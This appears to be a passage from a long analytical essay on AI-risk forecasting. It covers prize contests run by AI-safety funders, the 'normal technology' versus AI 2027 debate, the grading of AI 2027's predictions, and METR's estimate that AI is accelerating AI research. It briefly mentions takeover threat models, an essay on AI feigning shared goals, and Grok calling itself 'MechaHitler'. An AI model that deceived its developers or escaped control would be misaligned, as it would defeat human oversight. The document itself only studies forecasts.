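Two funders have offered prizes to people who challenge the funders' diagnosis. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, supplied the starting probabilities and wanted to find out quickly if "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow".

| Claim | Starting figure | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
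|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it ruins humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

An entry needed less evidence to win the top prize by reassuring the fund than by alarming it. By Bayes' rule, moving a judge from 15% to 3% takes evidence that favours the reassuring answer by about 5.7 to 1, while moving the same judge to 75% takes evidence that favours the alarming answer by 17 to 1.

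Beckstead conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters would review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of its largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. But the fund didn't plan to read every entry and relied partly on researchers it trusted to point out good ones, so a stranger would usually have had to impress someone in the network first.

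FTX went bankrupt in November, before the deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Some of the essays circulated anyway. The Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for extinction risk and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI will change the world without taking it over.

Open Philanthropy didn't want the entrants' work to go to waste, so it ran a smaller contest (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on two questions: how likely AGI is by 2043, and, if AGI arrives by 2070, how likely we are to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. An anonymous panel of its employees judged the essays. The judges' own answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from 5% to 50% on the second. Two thirds of an essay's mark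 depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and six winners:

- **$50,000:** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors expected to be either very rich or dead, they would save less and interest rates would be higher.
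- **$50,000:** Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap suddenly ahead of its good behaviour.
- **$37,500:** David Wheaton put the chance that AI will pretend to share its developers' goals at under 1% by default.
- **$37,500:** Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events.
- **$25,000:** Michael Cohen argued that an AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from causing an existential catastrophe.
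- **$25,000:** Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about the inputs to a risk estimate affects the result.

Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament. Open Philanthropy called the report the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

There is little evidence that the contest changed anybody's mind. The winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, but an organiser told readers not to assume that the essays had moved the judges' views very much. The announcement doesn't give the judges' probabilities from before and after they read the essays, and Schukraft notes that judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The funder's spending on AI has since grown a great deal, but AI also improved quickly over the same years, so the growth doesn't show that the judges ignored the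 essays. Outsiders would know much more if the judges had written down their probabilities before reading, after reading and a year later.

#### What the judges select for

Luck helps decide who wins any contest this size. Even if all 135 essays were equally good and the judges' errors followed a bell curve, the top essay would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above average.

A panel that shares the view under challenge also selects for a certain kind of critic. Beckstead said he liked valid deductive arguments, explicit probabilities and experts who were comfortable with both. A historian who thinks a probability for 2070 is meaningless would struggle to move a judge from 15% to 7%. Even a critic with a decisive argument may lose if the judges find it unfamiliar. Suppose the argument ought to cut their estimate of the risk from 15% to just under 3%. Judges who fully accept it would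 award $1.5 million. Judges who think it has only a 30% chance of being right, and would otherwise stay at 15%, would move to about 11%, which isn't low enough for even the $500,000 prize.

The funder's employees judged the 2023 contest. When a critic asked for outside judges, an organiser conceded that the panel might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview. Employees were still sensible judges, because the contest was meant to inform the funder's own grants and an outsider can't say what changes a grantmaker's mind. But the contest isn't proof that the funder's view survived its strongest critics, because the employees also decided which critics were strong.

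Prizes can reward alarm too. LessWrong's moderators removed an announcement of a contest for persuasive arguments from the front page, which they reserve for posts that explain rather than persuade.

### What one number or one story leaves out

People who disagree about AI can compare their P(doom) figures, but they can infer almost nothing from them about what each person wants done. Suppose one person puts P(doom) at 50% and thinks a proposed law would cut it to 49%, while another puts it at 5% and thinks the law would cut it to 2%. The second person has the stronger reason to support the law, despite sounding far less worried. A legislator deciding how to vote should ask each of them how much the law would change their figure.

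The number also depends heavily on the method used to estimate it. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split the argument for an AI catastrophe into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. With six steps, a probability of 60% for each gives 4.7%, while 80% gives 26%. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, calls Carlsmith's method a fallacy. People who multiply many steps can easily forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have already happened, or that a catastrophe might happen another way.

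Yudkowsky's larger charge was that Open Philanthropy had used two estimates to guide its funding, Carlsmith's 5% and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 median date for AGI, which was about 30 years away. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI would have to address those views if it wanted funding. He asked for evidence that anyone more worried had controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and said that merely tolerating dissent didn't count.

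Several people replied that he had misdescribed what the movement believed. Toby Ord reported a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known staff at an Oxford institute, privately drew their forecasts for AGI. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034. William MacAskill remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had forecast something more demanding than AGI, a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, and he still considered about 2050 a reasonable date for it.

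These replies correct the account of what people thought, but none names a more worried person who controlled a large budget. Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly his memory of conversations, and he founded an organisation that wanted the money. The charge therefore remains unproved. If the charge is right, the funder was too calm about AI because of its incentives.

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, the opposite of the error that multiplying a chain of steps can produce, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance, though it may still be the most likely single path. Detail also lets critics say exactly which step they reject. But an argument about whether step six happens in 2027 or 2029 leaves little attention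 for harms the scenario omits. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the public worries much more about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance from AI than about extinction.

### Normal technology or approaching superintelligence?

*AI 2027* and the essay that became its main rival, *AI as Normal Technology*, both appeared in April 2025. The rival essay, written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes current AI, predicts its foreseeable future and recommends how to treat it. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects arrive gradually. After somebody invents a technique, companies have to build products with it and customers have to reorganise their work around those products, which took decades with electricity. A normal technology can still have large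 effects, and they count both electricity and the internet as normal.

People who think superintelligence is near expect AI to speed up its own development. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both teams wrote together for Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, now thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, though he says they also might not.

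Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied to the normal-technology essay with AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes the essay's claims that people will adopt advanced AI slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. Events can test at least the first two claims. He also denies that controlling AI is enough if its goals are wrong, and that society can put off preparing for speculative or distant risks. Those points depend less on forecasts, because someone who gives superintelligence only a 10% chance may still want to prepare for it.

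The two sides agree on more remedies than their diagnoses suggest. Kapoor and his co-authors on the joint article want independent audits, openness from developers, governments that can track AI progress, and a ban on AI running critical systems by itself. They also want to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. An official can support these measures without first deciding which account is right.

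#### Where Narayanan stands in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He thinks no achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

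That exception is reasonable, but it makes the two accounts hard to tell apart in advance, because they differ most about what happens after the break. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is therefore important evidence. METR estimated that the company's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the estimate because of METR's industry ties, Anthropic's redactions and the share sale, which was then days away. If the estimate is right, a doubling of speed isn't yet a runaway, but it does make the exception more than a theoretical possibility.

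A commenter on the EA Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. There is no agreed test for this, so people can argue about whether an assistant meets that standard. People also change sides for poor reasons. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, since one product is weak evidence about the long run.

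Each side also says the other's view is popular because it is appealing. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, would like it to be true. This may be true, but it is no better an argument than saying that doom sells. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) instead criticizes the word "normal", treating it as a rhetorical choice that critics of AI in education should reject.

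### The fight over labels

People who worry about extinction from AI have never agreed on a name for themselves. Many used "AI safety" until others applied it to bias and misinformation, then moved to "AI alignment", whose meaning also broadened. Yudkowsky's "AI notkilleveryoneism" didn't catch on. "Doomer" came from their opponents, though some have adopted it. The word covers both someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and wants better testing and someone who gives it a 95% chance and wants to close the AI companies, so an argument against one can seem to refute both.

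People who use "safety" approvingly may want different things. Tech Policy Press calls it a "boundary object", a term that lets groups work together without sharing a definition. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed harms such as discrimination in ordinary use, while California's 2024 bill SB 1047 addressed mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could be safe by one standard and dangerous by the other.

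Some labels contain a claim that a reader can check:

- **"Cult"** is a claim about how a group treats its members, such as whether they can challenge a leader or leave without losing their friends. The answer may differ between one small group and the wider network, and it has no bearing on how AI works.
- **"Regulatory capture"** means that companies have bent a regulator or its rules to their own advantage. A reader should look at the rule itself. A test costing $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. If the rule exempts small companies, the charge is much weaker.
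- **"Dark money"** means political spending from undisclosed donors. The investor Marc Andreessen has used the phrase for efforts to warn people about AI. It doesn't fit grants that a funder publishes, but it may fit others. The industry spends heavily too: Leading the Future, a political network that venture capitalists and AI executives back, has reported raising more than $75 million.

Effective altruists are given contradictory political labels. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that Silicon Valley places them just to the right of Elizabeth Warren and that the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

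### Critics of the movement

Many criticisms of the AI safety community would still matter if AI were as dangerous as the community believes. In a 2024 survey of 17 prominent safety experts, the METR researcher Daniel Filan compared the field to a world in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. The comparison is damaging because it assumes the danger is real. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was part of the inspiration for OpenAI, so warnings about an AI race may have helped to start it, though it is impossible to know whether someone else would have started it anyway.

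Transformer also criticises the community for relying on private meetings with officials and neglecting voters. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the community will lose to the industry's money unless it allies with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that such an alliance might drop extinction risk from its demands and waste the field's main asset, its reputation for expertise. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, have moved towards McCoy's position, and met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. The two sides broadly agree on the problem but disagree about what to do about it.

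In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as humanity's only protection. That describes some company leaders well, but not campaigners for a pause, who think people can still choose not to build superintelligence and don't trust the companies to protect anyone.

The writer Venkatesh Rao, who has friends in the community, makes the criticism that bears most directly on the forecasts. In *EA Safety* (2026), he argues that the community's members are good at expressing uncertainty inside a model and bad at doubting the model. Someone may lower an estimate from 80% to 60% without asking whether the categories in the calculation make sense, or whether people in another discipline see something those categories can't express.

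A forecaster can partly answer this by putting a probability on the model itself. If the model gives a 20% risk, and the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of being sound and puts the risk at 2% if it is not, the overall figure is 11%. But the 2% is mostly a guess if the forecaster has no good account of what happens when the model fails. Rao's own account has a related weakness, because it groups philanthropists, rationalists, safety researchers and part of the AI industry into a single "EA formation" with a shared style of reasoning, though people within it disagree about both the danger and the remedy.

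None of these critics needs to show that AI is safe, and most aren't trying to. Ramez Naam (2026) does address the technology in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, making a sceptic's case about whether self-improving AI would rapidly outstrip human abilities. If he is right, the community's central fear is less likely to come true, whether or not its members are insular. Making them less insular won't remove the danger if he is wrong.

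## Grading published scenarios after the fact

Some of the community's best-known forecasts are now old enough to check. Many of them are stories, though, and an admirer and a critic can read the same story and come back with a list of hits and a list of misses. A fair grader should:

1. Copy out the claim as it stood on the day of publication, including any graphs and footnotes.
2. Find out what the authors actually expected, which may differ from the story they told.
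3. Choose the measure before looking at the results.
4. Decide who does the marking. Authors know what they meant, but they also want a good mark.
5. Count the predictions that nobody graded, and ask why.

### What *AI 2027* claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published April 3, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

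The title gives the year the authors thought most likely, which isn't the same as their median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (a runaway burst of AI improving AI) had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning they thought there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. Their forecast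 hasn't failed if that happens, although anyone who took the title as the forecast will have been misled.

### The authors' first grading

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the leading company in the story reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI, worth $300 billion when the story came out, reached $500 billion in October. A rise that took two or three months in the story took six in reality, so the pace was about 0.4.

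| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Of the 15 predictions with numbers, 7 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors instead averaged each category separately and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66%.

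Some invented figures show why the two methods differ. Suppose all seven predictions about computing power were exactly on pace, and the other eight averaged 0.53 and fell evenly into four categories. Then

$$\frac{7 \times 1.00 + 8 \times 0.53}{15} \approx 0.75 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{1.00 + 4 \times 0.53}{5} \approx 0.62$$

The authors' choice seems right to me. They think the main uncertainty about timelines is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, so seven predictions about the amount of computing power shouldn't make up nearly half the grade. They also chose the less flattering figure, which makes their grading easier to trust.

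The measured progress also depends on the starting score. The authors say SWE-bench scores stood at 72% when the story began, so by mid-2025 models had covered only about a fifth of the distance to 85%. But a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread by the user tdo, put the best score at publication at about 64%. From that starting point, models had covered half the distance.

Readers of that thread also compared the story with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks 80% of the time, while a curve the authors had published seemed to put the figure at four hours by the end of 2025. The curve turned out to contain an error. According to the AI Futures Project, the real time horizon has grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the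 authors' model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. The published forecast should be graded at 0.66, because that is the curve people saw. The 1.04 is useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

#### What the numbers leave out

The authors also judged most of their predictions without numbers to be on pace. Some of these were easy to get right. In the story, OpenBrain writes a document on how its model should behave, and the authors admit that companies were already doing this in April 2025. Other predictions were vague enough to dispute. The authors had predicted that 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting, and the authors weren't sure how much that should count against the prediction.

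Predictions about safety are even harder to grade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that graders can check benchmark scores and revenue, but can't check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The 65% figure therefore covers how fast AI is improving but leaves out most of what makes the scenario frightening.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment from the previous autumn, was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. Covering five months of the scenario in six months is a pace of about 83%. But the SWE-bench prediction can't have come true by then, because the best score was still only 81% at the end of the year. The post also concedes that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

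### A higher mark in August

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Faster progress may explain some of the rise, but they had also changed which predictions they counted. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including one for SWE-bench that had been far off, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been accurate. They also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data. To learn how much of the rise came from faster progress, they would have to apply the August rules to the February data.

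Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they used to measure this showed no progress, although they think AI has become much more prominent and that they may have picked the wrong survey. Another miss was the prediction that the Chinese government would have merged its AI projects by the middle of 2026 and be devoting large amounts of computing power to them. The authors saw no sign of this. They were about right on how far China's best models lag behind America's (six months in the story, about seven in reality).

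The authors also turn the pace into a date. The story reaches its first big milestone, the automation of coding, at about the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At a pace of p, the milestone arrives in

$$2025.25 + \frac{1.75}{p}$$

A pace of 0.75 puts the date in mid-2027. February's 0.65 puts it at the end of that year, and the rejected 0.84 puts it in the spring, so the choice of average moves the date by about seven months.

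This formula stretches the whole scenario by the same amount. But the part about 2027 depends on AI accelerating its own development, which is where the scenario differs from the rival "normal technology" view. Good grades for the early chapters are therefore only weak evidence for the later ones.

### Following the authors' dates

The authors have revised their forecasts several times and have used at least four milestones, which a reader can easily confuse.

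| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman coder | AI can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would sooner rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
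| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI 2027 team moved its forecast dates later during 2025. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out. By January 2026, his median for an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032. The team then moved its dates earlier three times in 2026.

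| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, if nobody slows AI down | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows AI down | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

Kokotajlo's August and November forecasts look almost the same in his column, but the November one is for a much harder milestone. In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so on a like-for-like comparison his forecast moved by about a year or more.

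The forecast is also conditional. Until August, some of the authors allowed for possible government intervention and others didn't. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable question, but it makes the forecast harder to grade. If a superhuman researcher doesn't arrive in 2027, the authors can blame any slowdown that took place, and a grader will have to estimate how much delay it caused.

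#### Why the dates moved

In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of new measurements from METR. He also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, since getting from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings. About a third of his 18-month revision may therefore have come from a judgement about how good AI needs to be.

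In August the authors added a simpler method based on "uplift", the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. If uplift is now u, and u − 1 doubles every d months until uplift reaches 20, the wait in months is

$$d \times \log_2 \frac{19}{u - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's guesses of u = 2 and d = 5 give 21 months, or May 2028. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4, which would give September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of at most 1.2, which would give May 2029, though METR thought its figure was too low because the developers who valued AI most were less willing to take part.

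Kokotajlo was struck that this method, a revenue forecast and the older time-horizon method all gave nearly the same date. But the same people guessed the inputs for all three. As the AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote, they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

The August forecasts came with ranges, which will be easier to score than a story. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder arrives between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. If the milestone arrives in 2028, both ranges will have included it, but Kokotajlo will deserve more credit because his was narrower.

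### Forecasters who used the same models

The timeline models behind *AI 2027* evidently left plenty of room for judgement. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models before publication, adapted them, and arrived at a later date. Their median for a superhuman coder was 2032, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress.

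During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians moved later, towards FutureSearch's, which made FutureSearch's more cautious forecast look wise. In early 2026 they moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its own median only from 2032 to 2031. Its chart treats superhuman coders and Automated Coders as one milestone, so it slightly understates how much later Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates became in 2025. These revisions don't settle which forecast is better, because someone else's new forecast can't prove a forecast for 2031 wrong.

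FutureSearch found the scenario's resemblance to events unnerving. In the story, the Defense Department starts contracting directly with OpenBrain in early 2026, and Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. OpenBrain's model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, much as Anthropic reported of Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially restricted to about 40 organisations. Some other parallels are looser. Officials in the story sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027, while the Pentagon designated an entire company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk in February 2026.

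FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many of the story's details were right. Someone who searches a long story for correct details will find some, and each one seems more impressive if nobody lists the wrong ones. To avoid this, a grader could pick 50 sentences at random and check each one against the news.

### METR's November estimate

The largest revision followed METR's November 5, 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen people.

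METR reported that the pace had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. This finding applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that AP (2026) left out of its summary.

The public evidence comes mainly from a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this score 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup, and guesses, much less confidently, that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it.

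If s is the total speed-up, the part due to AI is then 1 + 0.8(s − 1), so a total of 1.9 gives about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew this figure from the report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculated that it is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given a probability of under 4% for a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

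They deserve credit for reporting this prominently and looking for what was wrong with the model. One surprise at the 4% level doesn't prove that the model is broken, but this one involved the quantity that matters most to the story, and their other versions of the model had given it an even lower chance.

The size of the surprise depends on which of METR's figures one uses. With the total of 1.4 from all developers' models, the part due to AI is only 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so Greenblatt's forecast would have been about right by that figure.

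Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. That is plausible, but METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides are very unsure how to combine it.

#### Updating on a noisy surprise

One new method keeps only the model runs in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median of those runs reaches a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. This treats METR's estimate of the speedup as exact, but the true figure may be lower.

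Suppose someone trusted the August model and gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose too that a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to about 29%, so METR's figure would still probably be too high. The authors have reasons to raise the probability further, since they also doubt the model and have other evidence. But most of their other methods also extrapolate from Anthropic's data. The more cautious results are later, between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

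Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of these updates came months late. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report, and staff at the AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating. If he is right, the forecasters were reacting too slowly to public evidence. Three revisions in a row in 2026 moved the forecast dates earlier, which is consistent with this, but three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

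Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people had been treating as one. He considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. The doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments makes extra research labour nearly useless, but such a shortage could still start to matter later.

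Two weeks after its Anthropic report, METR published a broader update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. One contributor, Nikola Jurkovic, had worked on the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, so there is overlap between the people who measure capabilities and those who use the measurements to forecast. Not all the results favoured early dates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A superhuman AI researcher would need that kind of judgement as well as coding skill.

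### The forecasts of 2021 and 2024

Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the next five years of AI in enough detail that, according to Alexander in *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date might take it for a somewhat garbled history. Alexander also lists its errors. The post predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander was promoting Kokotajlo's new scenario when he wrote this, and the five years weren't over yet.

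"Situational Awareness" (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In a scorecard from mid-2026, a volunteer marked three of eight predictions from the essay as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. By then, investment in AI had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. He was wrong that openly available models would fade, since the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leading models.

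Even that miss depends on how one reads the claim. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay private, he was right. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's advice to lock up company secrets depends on it, and said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the verdict. Few graders set such a condition, and doing so makes it much harder to adjust the marks later to suit a favourite. Marks also go out of date quickly. The grader judged revenue to be well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year, but the combined annual rate of OpenAI and Anthropic reached that amount in July.

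### Do the errors lean towards drama?

If attention rewards dramatic forecasts, the best-known ones should tend to predict too much, too soon. The errors so far are more mixed.

| Forecast | What it got wrong | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | Expected algorithms to improve 30% a year; the figure was about 200% | Too slow |
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | Dates for chip controls and Diplomacy | Too slow |
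| "What 2026 Looks Like" | A rise in AI propaganda | Too dramatic |
| *AI 2027* | Coding scores in 2025 | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | Slightly too slow |
| *AI 2027* | China merging its AI projects by mid-2026 | Too dramatic |
| August 2026 model | Under 4% for the speed-up METR then estimated | Too slow, if METR is right |

Cotra's error compounds into a large difference. Over five years, efficiency grows about 4-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200% a year. A retrospective by Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, traces the error to a paper about an easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Cotra had said she was less sure of her estimate of this rate than of any other number.

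These forecasters have predicted technical advances too late at least as often as too early, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did with the Mathematical Olympiad. They have exaggerated more when predicting how people and governments would react. With so few cases this pattern could be chance, but it isn't what one would expect if a taste for drama had made all their predicted dates earlier.

The evidence can't completely clear the forecasters, because the most dramatic claims in *AI 2027*, about runaway progress and loss of control, can't be tested yet. A forecaster who is careful about next year's benchmark, where a mistake will soon be embarrassing, could still be careless when predicting the end of the world.

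#### Famous because they came true

People remember "What 2026 Looks Like" partly because it did well. Suppose 200 people wrote detailed forecasts of AI in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing that well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A reader who hears only about the successful forecast can't tell skill from luck without knowing how many others tried.

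*AI 2027* is a better test because it became famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. Its record so far is respectable. It predicted coding agents and revenue well and China poorly, and progress has been somewhat slower than the fast pace it described. This makes it more likely that Kokotajlo's 2021 success was more than luck, though by the time of *AI 2027* he had worked at OpenAI and knew far more than he had in 2021. Alexander mentions two earlier scenarios that tried something similar, by writers known as L Rudolf L and Josh C. Grading those in the same way would show whether *AI 2027* was more accurate than less famous scenarios.

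## Testing for an echo chamber

A group can forecast fairly well and still be closed to outside criticism. Critics often call the AI safety community an echo chamber, usually as an insult, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has defined the term precisely enough to test the claim.

### Bubbles and chambers

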